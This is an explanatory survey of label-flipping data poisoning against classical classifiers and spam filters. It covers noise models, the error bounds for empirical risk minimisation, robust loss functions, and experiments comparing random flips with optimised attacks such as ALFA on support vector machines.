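# Random and strategic label flipping: when uninformed noise is enough to defeat a learner

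## What is label flipping, and what counts as defeating a learner?

Label flipping means changing the answers attached to a machine-learning system's training examples so that some of them are wrong. It can happen by accident, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button, or on purpose. Learning theorists have studied wrong labels since the 1980s under the name of label noise. Security researchers treat deliberate flipping as a form of data poisoning, which is an attack made through the training data. An attacker can choose which labels to flip carefully or at random. Random flipping is much easier because it requires no access to the system or knowledge of how it works. How much less damage it does than careful flipping depends on the attacker's goal.

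A webmail spam filter can learn from its users. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described how Gmail drew on users' clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Each message that a user judges this way can become a training example, which pairs an input (the message, including its sender, words and links) with a label ("spam" or "not spam"). Supervised learning uses such pairs to produce a rule that labels any message, including those nobody has judged.

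Such a rule has two error rates. Its training error is the share of training examples on which its answer differs from the attached label. Its test error is the probability P[h(x) ≠ c(x)] that it gets a new message x wrong, where h is the learned rule and c is the true one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls error against the truth "risk" and error against labels that may be wrong "disagreement rate". The learner can measure only disagreement with the labels it has, and wrong labels do harm by making that measurement a bad guide to the risk.

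The standard way to choose a rule is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data from a fixed set of candidates. Suppose the filter sorts mail into kinds, for instance by sender, and each candidate rule gives one answer per kind. ERM is then a majority vote within each kind. If 180 of the 200 training messages from one sender are labelled "spam", the filter blocks that sender, and the other 20 labels don't change the outcome.

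### How much freedom the flipper has

The flip rate η is the share of training labels that end up wrong. Two data sets with the same flip rate can have wrong labels in very different places, and the usual models of label noise differ in how much control the flipper has over which labels are flipped.

Under uniform label noise, each label flips independently with the same probability, whatever the example. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed this model in 1988, and many theorists still call it random classification noise.

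Class-dependent noise has two flip probabilities, one for each true class. Spam labels can have this kind of noise even when nobody mislabels mail on purpose. As Taylor and colleagues pointed out, many Gmail users seldom or never reported spam, and many hardly ever looked in the spam folder for legitimate mail. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most of it could enter the training data as "not spam". If 40% of messages are spam, 30% of those are labeled "not spam", and 1% of legitimate messages are labeled "spam", then the flip rate is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 12.6%, and nearly all of the errors are spam labeled "not spam". The theory usually requires the two probabilities to add up to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half.

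With bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the probability of a flip may vary from one example to the next but never exceeds a fixed limit below one half. Diochnos motivates this model by noting that people find examples near the border between classes harder to judge. Bulk mail is one such example, because some users want it and others do not.

In the next model, malicious classification noise, a coin still decides which labels are open to tampering, but an adversary chooses whether to flip each of those and may take earlier examples into account. In a two-class task, this choice gives the adversary no advantage over uniform noise against ERM. Declining to flip a label leaves it correct, so the data contain no more wrong labels than if every label open to tampering were flipped. Diochnos works through the case where the true rule is among a finite set of candidates. Compared with flipping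 it, leaving a label correct either keeps the true rule's lead over a bad rule the same or widens it by two mistakes, so ERM needs no more examples than under uniform noise.

Adversarial label noise lets an attacker choose which labels to change, up to a share η of all labels. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, list it under its usual theoretical name, agnostic noise. Diochnos prefers to call such attacks poisoning, because the attacker starts with a budget (the number or share of labels he may change) and picks his own targets. Strategic flipping uses that freedom to do the most damage the budget allows. With more than two classes, the attacker also has to choose which wrong label to assign. The label-flipping formula in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) swaps the label in a two-class task and otherwise picks another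 class at random.

In all of these models, the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) explicitly allows the attacker to flip a limited number of existing labels, but not to edit features or add examples. Others use the term "label flipping" more loosely. For example, the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes creating new examples with wrong labels.

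The distinction matters because an attacker who controls whole examples is far stronger than one who can change only labels. Suppose a rare kind of message makes up 5% of all mail, and a filter must keep its error below 5%, so it has to classify this kind correctly. An attacker may replace each training example with probability η, and always substitutes a copy of the rare message with the wrong label. Correctly labeled copies then arrive at a rate of (1 − η) × 5%, and wrongly labeled ones at a rate of η. The two rates are equal when η = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, and from that point on no amount of data is enough to tell which label is right. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved the general theorem, which Diochnos reproves, that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if an attacker can rewrite whole examples at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. An attacker with the same 4.8% of chances who could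 change only labels would corrupt about 4.8% of the labels on the rare kind, and a majority vote would still give the right answer.

### What the flippers know, and whether they act together

How much attackers know is separate from how organised they are, and they can have several kinds of knowledge.

NIST grades attackers by what they know about the system, from white-box (the training data, the model and its settings) to black-box (little or nothing), with gray-box for everything between. That scale leaves out knowledge of the task. A spammer may have no idea how Gmail trains its filter and still know which messages are spam, since he wrote them. He can therefore invert, or give the wrong label every time. Someone who cannot tell spam from legitimate mail cannot do this, because it requires knowing the right label. An uninformed flipper, who knows neither the true rule nor the other data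 nor the learning algorithm, can do little more than label each message at random or give every message the same label.

Blanc and Valiant compare adversaries who see the sample before they corrupt it with adversaries who must commit to their changes beforehand. They prove that a learner can cancel the advantage of seeing the sample by collecting a larger one and training on a random part of it. Their upper bound on the larger sample's size grows with the fourth power of the original, so for an algorithm that uses 1,000 examples it is on the order of a trillion, ignoring constants. They also show that some tasks do need a polynomial increase. Both kinds of adversary may know the true rule and the algorithm, so the result is not evidence that an attacker who lacks that knowledge is just as dangerous.

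Attackers can coordinate without any expertise. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey drawn from Google's work against abuse, describes how users of the message board 4chan set out in 2017 to sink the CNN app's ranking with thousands of one-star ratings. Star ratings are not a spam filter's labels, but the method carries over because the group only had to agree on one false answer. Bursztein also counted at least four large attempts by spammers between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". The accounts that cast such votes may belong to people who know nothing about it. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers had bots voting "not spam" from hijacked accounts, and its detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts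 as potentially compromised. By contrast, a single annotator with access to the whole training set could work out the most damaging labels to change without involving anyone else.

A group can also coordinate to learn which label to use, even if no member knew it beforehand. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), a group that wants a classifier to stop linking some feature with some label pools data from a random subset of its members, estimates the most common alternative label, and has every member use it. Such groups usually change features as well as labels. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers groups that try to make a classifier associate a chosen feature with a chosen label, either by changing both features and labels or by changing features alone. A group that can only flip labels has fewer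 options than the groups in either paper.

### From a group to a flip rate

To compare a group of people with a noise model, one needs the flip rate that the group causes. Let α be the group share, the fraction of the training data that the group controls, and let q be the probability that a label from the group is wrong. If everyone else labels correctly, a randomly drawn training example is wrong only when it comes from the group and the group got it wrong, so

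η = αq.

A group that labels 20% of the data gets each label wrong with probability q. If it answers by coin toss, q is 1/2 and the flip rate across the whole dataset is 10%. If it inverts every label, q is 1 and the flip rate is 20%. The most damaging value of q depends partly on how the learner responds.

α is the attackers' share of the data, so if they are 1% of users but file 20% of the reports, α is 20%. This is one reason Bursztein advises platforms to limit how many examples each user can contribute. If honest users also err 5% of the time, the coin-tossing group brings the total share of wrong labels to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, and the inverting group brings it to 24%.

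This comparison doesn't cover a group that presses "not spam" on everything. If 40% of the group's mail is spam, its q is 0.4 and the flip rate is only 8%, lower than coin tossing would produce. But all the wrong labels are on spam, a fifth of which is now mislabeled. Coin tossing by a group whose mail is typical of everyone's produces uniform noise instead.

The gap between guessing and inverting also shrinks as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, a random answer is wrong nine times in ten, so the 20% group flips 18% of the labels without knowing the correct ones.

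### Four things to break

Suppose the 20% group tosses its coins and 10% of the labels are wrong. Whether the group has defeated the filter depends on its goal.

If the group wanted to lower overall accuracy, it has probably failed. In the majority-vote filter, a sender with 200 training messages has about 20 wrong labels, far short of a majority. The damage is confined to senders with very little data. With three messages, the chance that at least two labels are wrong is 2.8% (10.4% if the group inverts labels). NIST calls attacks meant to lower overall accuracy availability attacks, and warns that simple label flipping may need a large percentage of the samples to achieve this.

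If the group wants to get only one particular spammer's mail through, it has to flip 101 of that sender's 200 labels. In a training set of 100,000 messages, that is a flip rate of about 0.1%, and overall accuracy would barely change. Random flips at the same rate, which the attacker can't direct at chosen labels, would change an average of 0.2 of that sender's labels. NIST considers label flipping an effective way to cause errors on chosen inputs, provided that the attacker controls the labels that matter.

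A less obvious way to defeat a learner is to make it fragile, so that it scores well on ordinary inputs but fails when someone alters an input slightly. Fragility is usually measured by adversarial risk, the probability that some small change to a test input makes the classifier err. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, study classifiers that interpolate, meaning they fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Such a classifier gives the wrong answer at every mislabelled training point, so a small change can make it misclassify a nearby input that it had classified correctly. A large neural network can interpolate conflicting labels in this way, but the majority-vote filter cannot. Paleka and Sanyal describe uniform noise as neither the most realistic model nor the most adversarial. They nevertheless prove that, given somewhat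 more data and a slightly larger permitted change, it guarantees nearly as much adversarial risk as the worst poisoning at the same flip rate, so an uninformed group may do most of the damage an expert could.

The remaining goal is to make the learner need more examples and more checking. Every wrong label cancels a right one in the vote, so at a 10% flip rate 200 labels give a margin of 160 instead of 200. The learner can make up the difference with more examples, but in the standard guarantee for ERM the number required grows without limit as uniform noise approaches one half, the rate at which two-class labels carry no information. A platform also has to check its filter, even when the flippers haven't changed any of the filter's answers. Bursztein recommends comparing each newly trained filter with the previous one and holding it back until it passes a hand-curated test set.

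## How much random noise can a learner absorb?

Given enough data, a learner can absorb uniform noise in a two-class task at any flip rate below one half. The noise makes every candidate rule look worse than it is but doesn't change their ranking, so the rule with the fewest apparent mistakes is still the best.

### Why the best rule stays best

Take a rule whose clean error (its error against the true labels) is r. It can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability (1 − η)r, or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability η(1 − r). If both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two classes. Adding the two cases gives

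noisy error = η + (1 − 2η) × clean error.

Suppose one spam rule has a clean error of 2% and another has 10%. At a flip rate of η = 0.3, their noisy errors are 30.8% and 34%. Both are high, but the better rule still has the lower error. At η = 0.5, every rule has a noisy error of 50%. Above 0.5 the order reverses, and ERM selects the rule with the highest clean error.

Angluin and Laird proved this in 1988. Diochnos points out that the order of the candidate rules stays the same even when none of them is perfect. If one is perfect, its error on the noisy labels is exactly the flip rate η, so the learner can find out how noisy its labels are. Angluin and Laird's procedure first guesses that η is at most 1/4, and accepts the guess if the best rule's rate of disagreement with a fresh sample is lower by a safety margin of 1/8. Otherwise it tries 3/8, then 7/16, and so on towards one half, halving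 the margin and taking roughly four times as many examples each round. With a true flip rate of 20%, it would normally stop at the second guess.

### The price in data

Noise at flip rate η multiplies the gap between two rules by 1 − 2η. In the example above, a gap of 8 percentage points became 3.2. Measuring a gap that is k times smaller takes about k² times as many examples, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data. It needs 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 times at 30%, and 100 times at 45%.

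The full guarantee, in the form that Diochnos gives, is that ERM finds a rule with error below ε, except with probability δ, if the number of examples is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where N is the number of candidate rules. For 1,000 candidates and ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives about 13,200 examples at a flip rate of 10%, 53,000 at 30% and 848,000 at 45%. A learner that knows only an upper limit on η has to put that limit into the formula, and so pays for the noise it fears. Laird later proved a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

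The same factor gives a rough effective sample size, the number of clean examples that would be as informative as the corrupted data. By this measure, 100,000 labels with 10% flipped are equivalent to about 64,000 clean ones. A group that supplies 20% of the data and answers by coin toss causes that flip rate. If the group had withheld its data, the learner would have kept 80,000 clean labels. Answering randomly therefore harms the learner more than withholding data does, although neither changes which rule is best.

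None of this gives a way to find the rule with the fewest mistakes, and for some simple families of rules that search is computationally intractable. In 1993 Michael Kearns described a large class of algorithms that avoid the problem. They rely on statistical queries, which are questions about how often something is true across the data, instead of looking at single examples, and they work with approximate answers. Suppose spam is any message that contains all the words on some secret list. To test whether a word is on the list, the algorithm estimates the share of all messages that lack the word and are spam. For a listed word that share is zero. With noisy labels, the measured share is η × (share lacking the word) + (1 − 2η) × (true share), by the earlier identity, so a learner can solve for the true share if η is known. If 60% of messages lack the word, the flip rate is 10%, and 6% of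 messages both lack the word and are labeled spam, then the true share is (0.06 − 0.1 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0, and the word is on the list. Kearns proved that any efficient algorithm of this kind has an efficient version that tolerates uniform noise at any rate below one half. Some problems have no efficient algorithm of this kind. The best-known example is parity, where the label depends on whether a count is odd or even.

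### More classes, and what agreement is worth

With K > 2 classes, the true label only has to be more common than each wrong label, which doesn't require a majority. If the flip rate is η and flips spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, the true label appears with probability 1 − η and each wrong one with probability η/(K − 1), so the true label leads until η reaches (K − 1)/K. For ten classes, that threshold is 90%. At a flip rate of 80%, the true label still makes up 20% of the labels on a given kind of input, and each wrong label about 8.9%.

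If all the flips on that input go to the same wrong class, the correct label loses its lead at 50%. The difference between 50% and 90% is the simplest measure of how much the flippers gain by agreeing.

We can express this as the share of the data that a group would need to defeat the learner, assuming that everyone else labels correctly and the learner has unlimited data. Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits.

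- If the members pick any of the ten digits at random, they never overturn the true label. Even with 99% of the data they add equally to every digit's count, and the honest 1% decides.
- If they recognise each digit and pick a random wrong one, they need 90% of the data.
- If they agree to answer "7" to everything, they need 50%, and the learner then gets every digit except 7 wrong.

The last group doesn't need to know anything about digits, yet it needs far less data than the group that recognises them all but has not agreed on an answer. When a task has many classes, agreeing on an answer helps more than knowing the correct labels. With two classes this advantage disappears, since there is only one wrong label to choose.

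### Why training methods can lose the guarantee

The identity concerns the number of mistakes, but neural networks aren't trained by minimising that number directly. Most small changes to the network leave the count the same and a few make it jump, so it gives no direction in which to improve. Training instead minimises a loss, a smoother penalty computed from the network's output. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the label it is given.

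Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when a loss inherits the tolerance of counting. Their condition is symmetry: for any output, the losses for all K possible labels must add up to the same constant C. Under uniform noise, an output then has an expected loss of (1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(K − 1), where L is its loss on the true label. Rearranged, this is

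Cη/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × L.

The noisy loss equals a constant plus the clean loss multiplied by a factor less than one, which is the same form as the identity for mistakes. The factor is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, so the network that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is 1 − p up to a constant multiple, where p is the probability the network gives the label. It meets the condition because the probabilities add up to one, so the losses over all the labels add up to a constant. Cross-entropy doesn't meet it because, in a two-class task, its losses on the two labels add up to 1.4 for a 50:50 output but 4.6 for an output that is 99% sure. With cross-entropy, noise therefore adds a penalty for confidence, and the size of this penalty differs from one network to another.

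Cross-entropy can still work without a guarantee. A network that could represent any function, trained on unlimited data, would learn the frequencies of the noisy labels, and its top answer would still be correct if the noise rate were below (K − 1)/K. Cross-entropy can fail when the model is too simple to match those frequencies everywhere, or has so little data for its size that it can memorise individual labels.

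Most standard alternatives to cross-entropy have the same gap. Practitioners like losses that are convex in the model's score, meaning that they never bend downwards, because these make simple models easy to train. With two classes, symmetry requires the loss on one label to equal a constant minus the loss on the other. If both losses are convex, each must also be concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. Brendan van Rooyen, Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson proposed this straight-line loss in 2015 under the name "unhinged" and showed that it is the only convex loss with the property. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, proved the equivalent result for many classes, provided the loss treats all classes alike and never rises as the score of the labelled class goes up. Many boosting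 algorithms depend on curved convex losses and are exposed to label noise for the same reason.

Robust losses have drawbacks too. When a network gives the attached label a probability of only 1%, cross-entropy pushes the score for that label upwards with a force of 0.99, and MAE with a force of about 0.01. MAE's weaker push protects the network from wrong labels, which tend to get low probabilities. But early in training the correct labels get low probabilities too, so the network may learn slowly or hardly at all. Lemire Paquin and colleagues explain that the unhinged loss, by contrast, keeps pushing on examples the network already gets right, but has no lower limit, so something else must keep the scores from growing forever. Other losses are a compromise, such as generalised cross-entropy, whose setting q moves it from cross-entropy (near 0) to MAE (at 1).

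### What networks and simpler classifiers do in practice

The best-known evidence that networks tolerate random labels comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which kept all the correctly labelled images in a data set and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were then correct, compared with 10.1 by pure chance, so the flip rate was 89%, just under the 90% limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a large network reached over 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network trained with five random labels per clean one had the correct class among its top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

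They also tested flips on MNIST that favoured particular classes, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, which is the limit predicted by the theory.

These results apply to adding noisy examples without reducing the number of clean labels, which is gentler than replacing good labels with bad ones. In the main experiments, the noisy examples repeated the same images, so each image carried many conflicting labels and the network could not memorise just one. Rolnick and colleagues tested whether this repetition mattered on a subset of MNIST with 2,500 clean labels, and found essentially the same accuracy when the noisy images were new. They also picked the best of four learning rates for each noise level, which would be harder without clean test data.

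In *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) ran experiments that are closer to an attack with a fixed budget. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random wrong ones and trained each network for 250 passes over the data. With cross-entropy, the standard loss, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (ten types of clothing) fell from 89% with clean labels to 62% at a flip rate of 50%. With generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, it fell only from 88% to 83%. So the labels still held most of the information needed, but training with standard cross-entropy failed to extract it.

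A loss with the full guarantee can still fail in practice, as MAE did on CIFAR-10. It reached 96% accuracy on MNIST with half the labels wrong, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 10%, no better than guessing, even with clean labels. The guarantee applies to the network with the lowest possible loss, and training never got near it. Networks trained with generalised cross-entropy did learn CIFAR-10, but their accuracy fell from 56% on clean labels to 41% at a flip rate of 50%. The best accuracy at that flip rate, 47%, came from one setting of Jana and Ghosh's new family of losses, which, like generalised cross-entropy, isn't symmetric.

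Simpler classifiers can do better than a network that memorises. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three of them on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to random wrong ones. Two were linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which score each class by a weighted sum of the pixels. The third was a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. On MNIST, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for logistic regression, 5 points for the SVM, and less than 1 point for the forest.

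The table sets their results on Fashion-MNIST beside those of Jana and Ghosh's networks, which had about 60,000 training images.

| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.0% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Linear SVM | 76.7% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Random forest | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| Neural network, cross-entropy | 88.9% | 80.2% | 74.0% |
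| Neural network, generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | 87.6% | 86.9% | 86.6% |

With clean labels, the cross-entropy network beats all three simpler models. At a 20% flip rate, it falls behind logistic regression and the forest, despite having more than seven times as much data. Jana and Ghosh attribute this to memorisation, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) also describes networks as prone to fit wrong labels late in training. The forest is probably steadier because each tree trains on a different random resample of the data, so the trees make different mistakes, which voting can cancel out.

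The figures for the simpler models are rough because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and 2,000 test images. Differences of a percentage point mean little, and chance probably explains why the SVM appears to do slightly better at 20% noise than at 10%. The large differences between models are much too big to be due to chance.

### What breaks the tolerance

Random errors cancel only when there are enough labels, which is why the majority-vote filter errs mostly on senders with few messages. Rolnick and colleagues found that neural networks also need a minimum number of clean labels, and that this number rises with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the networks needed about 2,000 clean labels with ten noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. This fivefold increase is close to what the theory predicts. In this set-up, noise shrinks the gap between rules in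 proportion to the clean share of the data, which falls from 1/11 to 1/51, so the total amount of data should grow about 21-fold and the number of clean labels about 4.6-fold.

When the class that matters is rare, random flips can make most of its labels wrong, even in a large data set. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are phishing, and each label flips between "phishing" and "safe" with probability 10%. About 10 of the 100 phishing messages are then labelled "safe" and about 990 safe messages are labelled "phishing", so about 92% of the 1,080 messages labelled "phishing" are safe. The true rule still makes the fewest mistakes on average, but anyone who tries to learn what phishing looks like from the messages with that label will mostly be studying safe mail. A guarantee about overall error is of little use here, because a filter that marks every message safe has an error of only 1%.

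The experiments above provide little evidence about this problem, since the classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are all about the same size. Khan and Abusaqer did report a score that weights each class equally, and it fell along with accuracy, as expected with balanced classes. Robust losses might even make matters worse for rare classes. MAE gives little weight to labels that look implausible, and a correct label on an unusual example can look as implausible as a wrong one.

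Noise concentrated in one subgroup can mislead a learner even when the overall flip rate is low, as with the single spammer's mail. Suppose 5% of a filter's mail is in Welsh, and 60% of the labels on that mail are wrong while all other labels are right. The overall flip rate is only 3%, so the true rule disagrees with 3% of the labels. A rule that gets all the Welsh mail wrong and the rest right disagrees with only 2%, so ERM prefers it, and more data makes this outcome more certain.

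Ghosh and colleagues proved that, with K classes, symmetric losses can tolerate flip rates that vary from input to input if the rate is below (K − 1)/K for every input and the best network's clean loss is zero. If that loss is a positive number ρ, the network trained on noisy labels can have a clean loss as high as ρ/(1 − Kη/(K − 1)), where η is the highest flip rate for any input. In a two-class task with ρ = 0.05 and η = 40%, that limit is 0.25, five times the best network's loss, even if nearly all the other labels are clean.

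Labelers who toss a coin for each message can't push a two-class flip rate above one half, so they can't teach the filter the wrong rule for Welsh mail. But if they label all the Welsh mail, half of those labels are wrong and the filter learns nothing from them, however many it collects. They would need to label only 5% of the training data to do this, which would raise the overall flip rate by 2.5 percentage points.

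## What does choosing the labels add at the same budget?

Random flipping spreads wrong labels over the whole data set, while an attacker who chooses the labels can use every flip where it changes the learner's answers. In a simple example with 100 training points, ten random flips cause less than 1% error on average, but ten well-chosen flips cause 19%. With real classifiers, the advantage ranges from very large to almost nothing, depending on the learner, the data and the attacker's goal.

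### Ten flips on a line

A training set has 100 points at positions 1 to 100 on a line. Points 1 to 50 belong to class A and points 51 to 100 to class B. The learner is given that a single boundary separates the classes, but not where it lies. It uses ERM, so it tries every boundary and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. An attacker may flip ten labels.

If the attacker picks the ten labels to flip at random, the boundary hardly moves. It would move right only if wrong labels outnumbered correct ones among the first few points after 50, and each point has only a one-in-ten chance of carrying a wrong label. About four times in five, no other boundary fits the labels better than the true one. On average, the learner's boundary ends up less than one point away from it.

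Now suppose he flips the labels of points 60 to 69 to A. The true boundary makes ten mistakes on the altered data. A boundary after point 69 fits all ten flipped labels and makes only nine mistakes, on points 51 to 59, so ERM puts the boundary there. This rule mislabels points 51 to 69, which make up 19% of the line.

The attacker spent nothing on the nine points in the gap, yet the learner now gets them wrong too. Other choices waste the budget:

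- Flipping the ten points next to the boundary (51 to 60) gives only 10% error.
- Flipping 61 to 70 leaves the true boundary and the false one tied at ten mistakes each.
- Flipping 91 to 100 does nothing, because a boundary beyond 100 would make 40 mistakes.

To find the best ten, the attacker has to know the true boundary, the positions of the other points and the kind of rule the learner fits, none of which an uninformed flipper knows.

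### Why a chosen flip can count twice

Ten flips can't do much better than 19% against ERM. Suppose the true rule is among the candidates, the attacker flips k labels, and a false rule disagrees with the true one on d training points. On the altered training set, the true rule makes exactly k mistakes and the false rule makes at least d − k. ERM can choose the false rule only if d − k ≤ k, which means d ≤ 2k. A flip rate of η can therefore make ERM wrong on at most a share 2η of the training points.

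Diochnos gives an example in which an attacker comes close to this ceiling. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the label depends only on how many bits are ones. ERM then takes a majority vote among strings with the same number of ones, just as the spam filter did for each sender. The attacker picks enough of these groups to cover a share ε of all strings and flips slightly more than half of the labels in each, which is slightly more than ε/2 of all labels. The learner then gets every string in those groups wrong, so its error is at least ε.

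The example needs long strings because the groups must be small enough for the attacker to cover a share ε without exceeding his budget. With ε = 10% and a budget of 6%, every group must hold less than 2% of the strings, which requires strings of about 1,600 bits. Diochnos proves the result only for this family of rules.

Kearns and Li's limit for malicious errors, ε/(1 + ε), applies to an attacker who is given random examples to corrupt but can rewrite them completely, including the inputs. If a rare input makes up 10% of the data, this attacker needs 9.1% of the examples to make its wrong labels as common as its right ones. An attacker who can only flip labels, but can choose which ones, needs just 5%, enough to flip half of the rare input's labels. He needs fewer because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one, while Kearns and Li's attacker mostly overwrites examples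 of other inputs.

The table compares the share of the data that different attackers need to stop a learner from guaranteeing an error below 10%. It assumes two classes, a worst-case distribution and unlimited data. The 50% figures are for ERM with a finite set of candidate rules that includes the true one.

| What the attacker controls | Share needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because labels flip at random | 50% |
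| The labels of randomly drawn examples | 50% |
| The inputs and labels of randomly drawn examples | 9.1% |
| The labels of examples he picks himself | 5% |

In this setting, the advantage of strategic flipping comes entirely from deciding where the wrong labels go.

### Finding the best labels to flip

On a line, the attacker can find the best flips by inspection. With real data he faces a two-level optimisation, which is one optimisation problem nested inside another. The inner problem is the learner's, which is to find the classifier with the lowest loss on whatever labels it receives. The outer problem is the attacker's. Among all sets of flips within his budget, he wants the set whose resulting classifier does worst on clean test data:

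maximise the test loss of f(z) over all label sets z with at most k flips, where f(z) minimises the training loss on z.

The attacker can't score a set of flips without working out how the learner will respond, and the effect of several flips together isn't the sum of their individual effects. On the line, flipping point 65 alone changes nothing, but flipping it together with its nine neighbours moves the boundary by 19 points. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), calculated that there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. They tried an exhaustive search but stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation.

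Attackers therefore use approximations. Xiao and colleagues' method, ALFA, replaces the outer goal with an easier one, which is to find labels that the original classifier would fit badly but a new classifier could fit well. It allows labels to be partly flipped, and alternates between training a classifier on the current labels and choosing the labels that best suit that classifier. Standard software solves both steps quickly. After five to ten rounds, ALFA fully flips the labels with the largest partial flips, up to the budget. This took about three seconds for 300 training examples, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible set of flips.

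Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, adapted this goal to neural networks trained with cross-entropy. Once the outputs of the original and the new network are fixed, the attacker's objective is a weighted sum of the labels, so choosing the labels is a linear programme, which computers can solve fast even with many variables. They also warn that such attacks can disguise a badly skewed data set as an easy one, because the new classifier fits the false labels so well. The same happens on a small scale on the line, where the learner finds a rule with only nine training mistakes although ten labels are wrong.

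### Attacks on support vector machines

Most of the early experiments attacked SVMs. An SVM fits a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and it penalises a mislabelled point in proportion to how far the point lies on the wrong side. A wrong label far from the boundary therefore influences it more than one close to it. ERM counts every mistake equally, which is why flipping the farthest points on the line achieved nothing. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, while one with an RBF kernel (a measure of similarity between nearby points) can bend its boundary around small groups of points.

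Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published the first of these attacks in 2011, in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, who later revised the attack, describe it in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015). It guesses many sets of flips and keeps the one that causes the most test error. It favours points that the clean SVM classifies confidently, and coordinates the flips in the two classes so that they all tilt the boundary the same way.

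In 2012, Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler strategies on ten real data sets. The first flipped labels at random. The second started with the points nearest the decision boundary, as a careless annotator might get the hard cases wrong. The third started with the farthest points, as a malicious annotator might mislabel the obvious cases. The table shows the share of labels each strategy had to flip to raise the SVM's error to 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss. The figures are averaged here over the ten data sets, with 200 training examples each.

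| Strategy | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Farthest first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Against the linear SVM, choosing which labels to flip reduces the number of flips needed by about a third compared with random flipping. The farthest-first rule achieves nearly all of that reduction without optimisation, since the attacker needs only a rough idea of which cases are obvious. Against the RBF kernel, ALFA needs less than half as many flips as random flipping, and the farthest-first rule achieves about 60% of that reduction. The nearest-first rule, by contrast, needs far more flips than random flipping.

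The averages don't show how much the results varied between data sets. With the RBF kernel, random flipping needed 41.8% of the labels on one set of satellite images, while ALFA needed 22.3%. On a forest-cover data set, the figures were 6.6% and 2.2%. Some of the SVMs misclassified more than a third of the test examples before any labels were flipped, so a smaller increase in error was enough to defeat them.

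More training data made the linear SVM harder to defeat with random flips but easier to defeat with ALFA. When the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, the share of labels that had to be flipped rose from 39.6% to 42.5% on average for random flipping, but fell from 29.5% to 26.0% for ALFA. With the RBF kernel, both attacks had to flip a larger share of labels when there was more data.

The 2015 paper tested four optimised attacks on five data sets, with SVM settings tuned on the clean data. Xiao and colleagues report that, at a flip rate of 20%, the optimised attacks pushed error close to 50% in some cases, while the simple strategies, including random flipping, hardly reached 30%. The most damaging attack overall, and by far the slowest, starts from single flips and grows them into sets whose effects reinforce each other, retraining the SVM as it goes.

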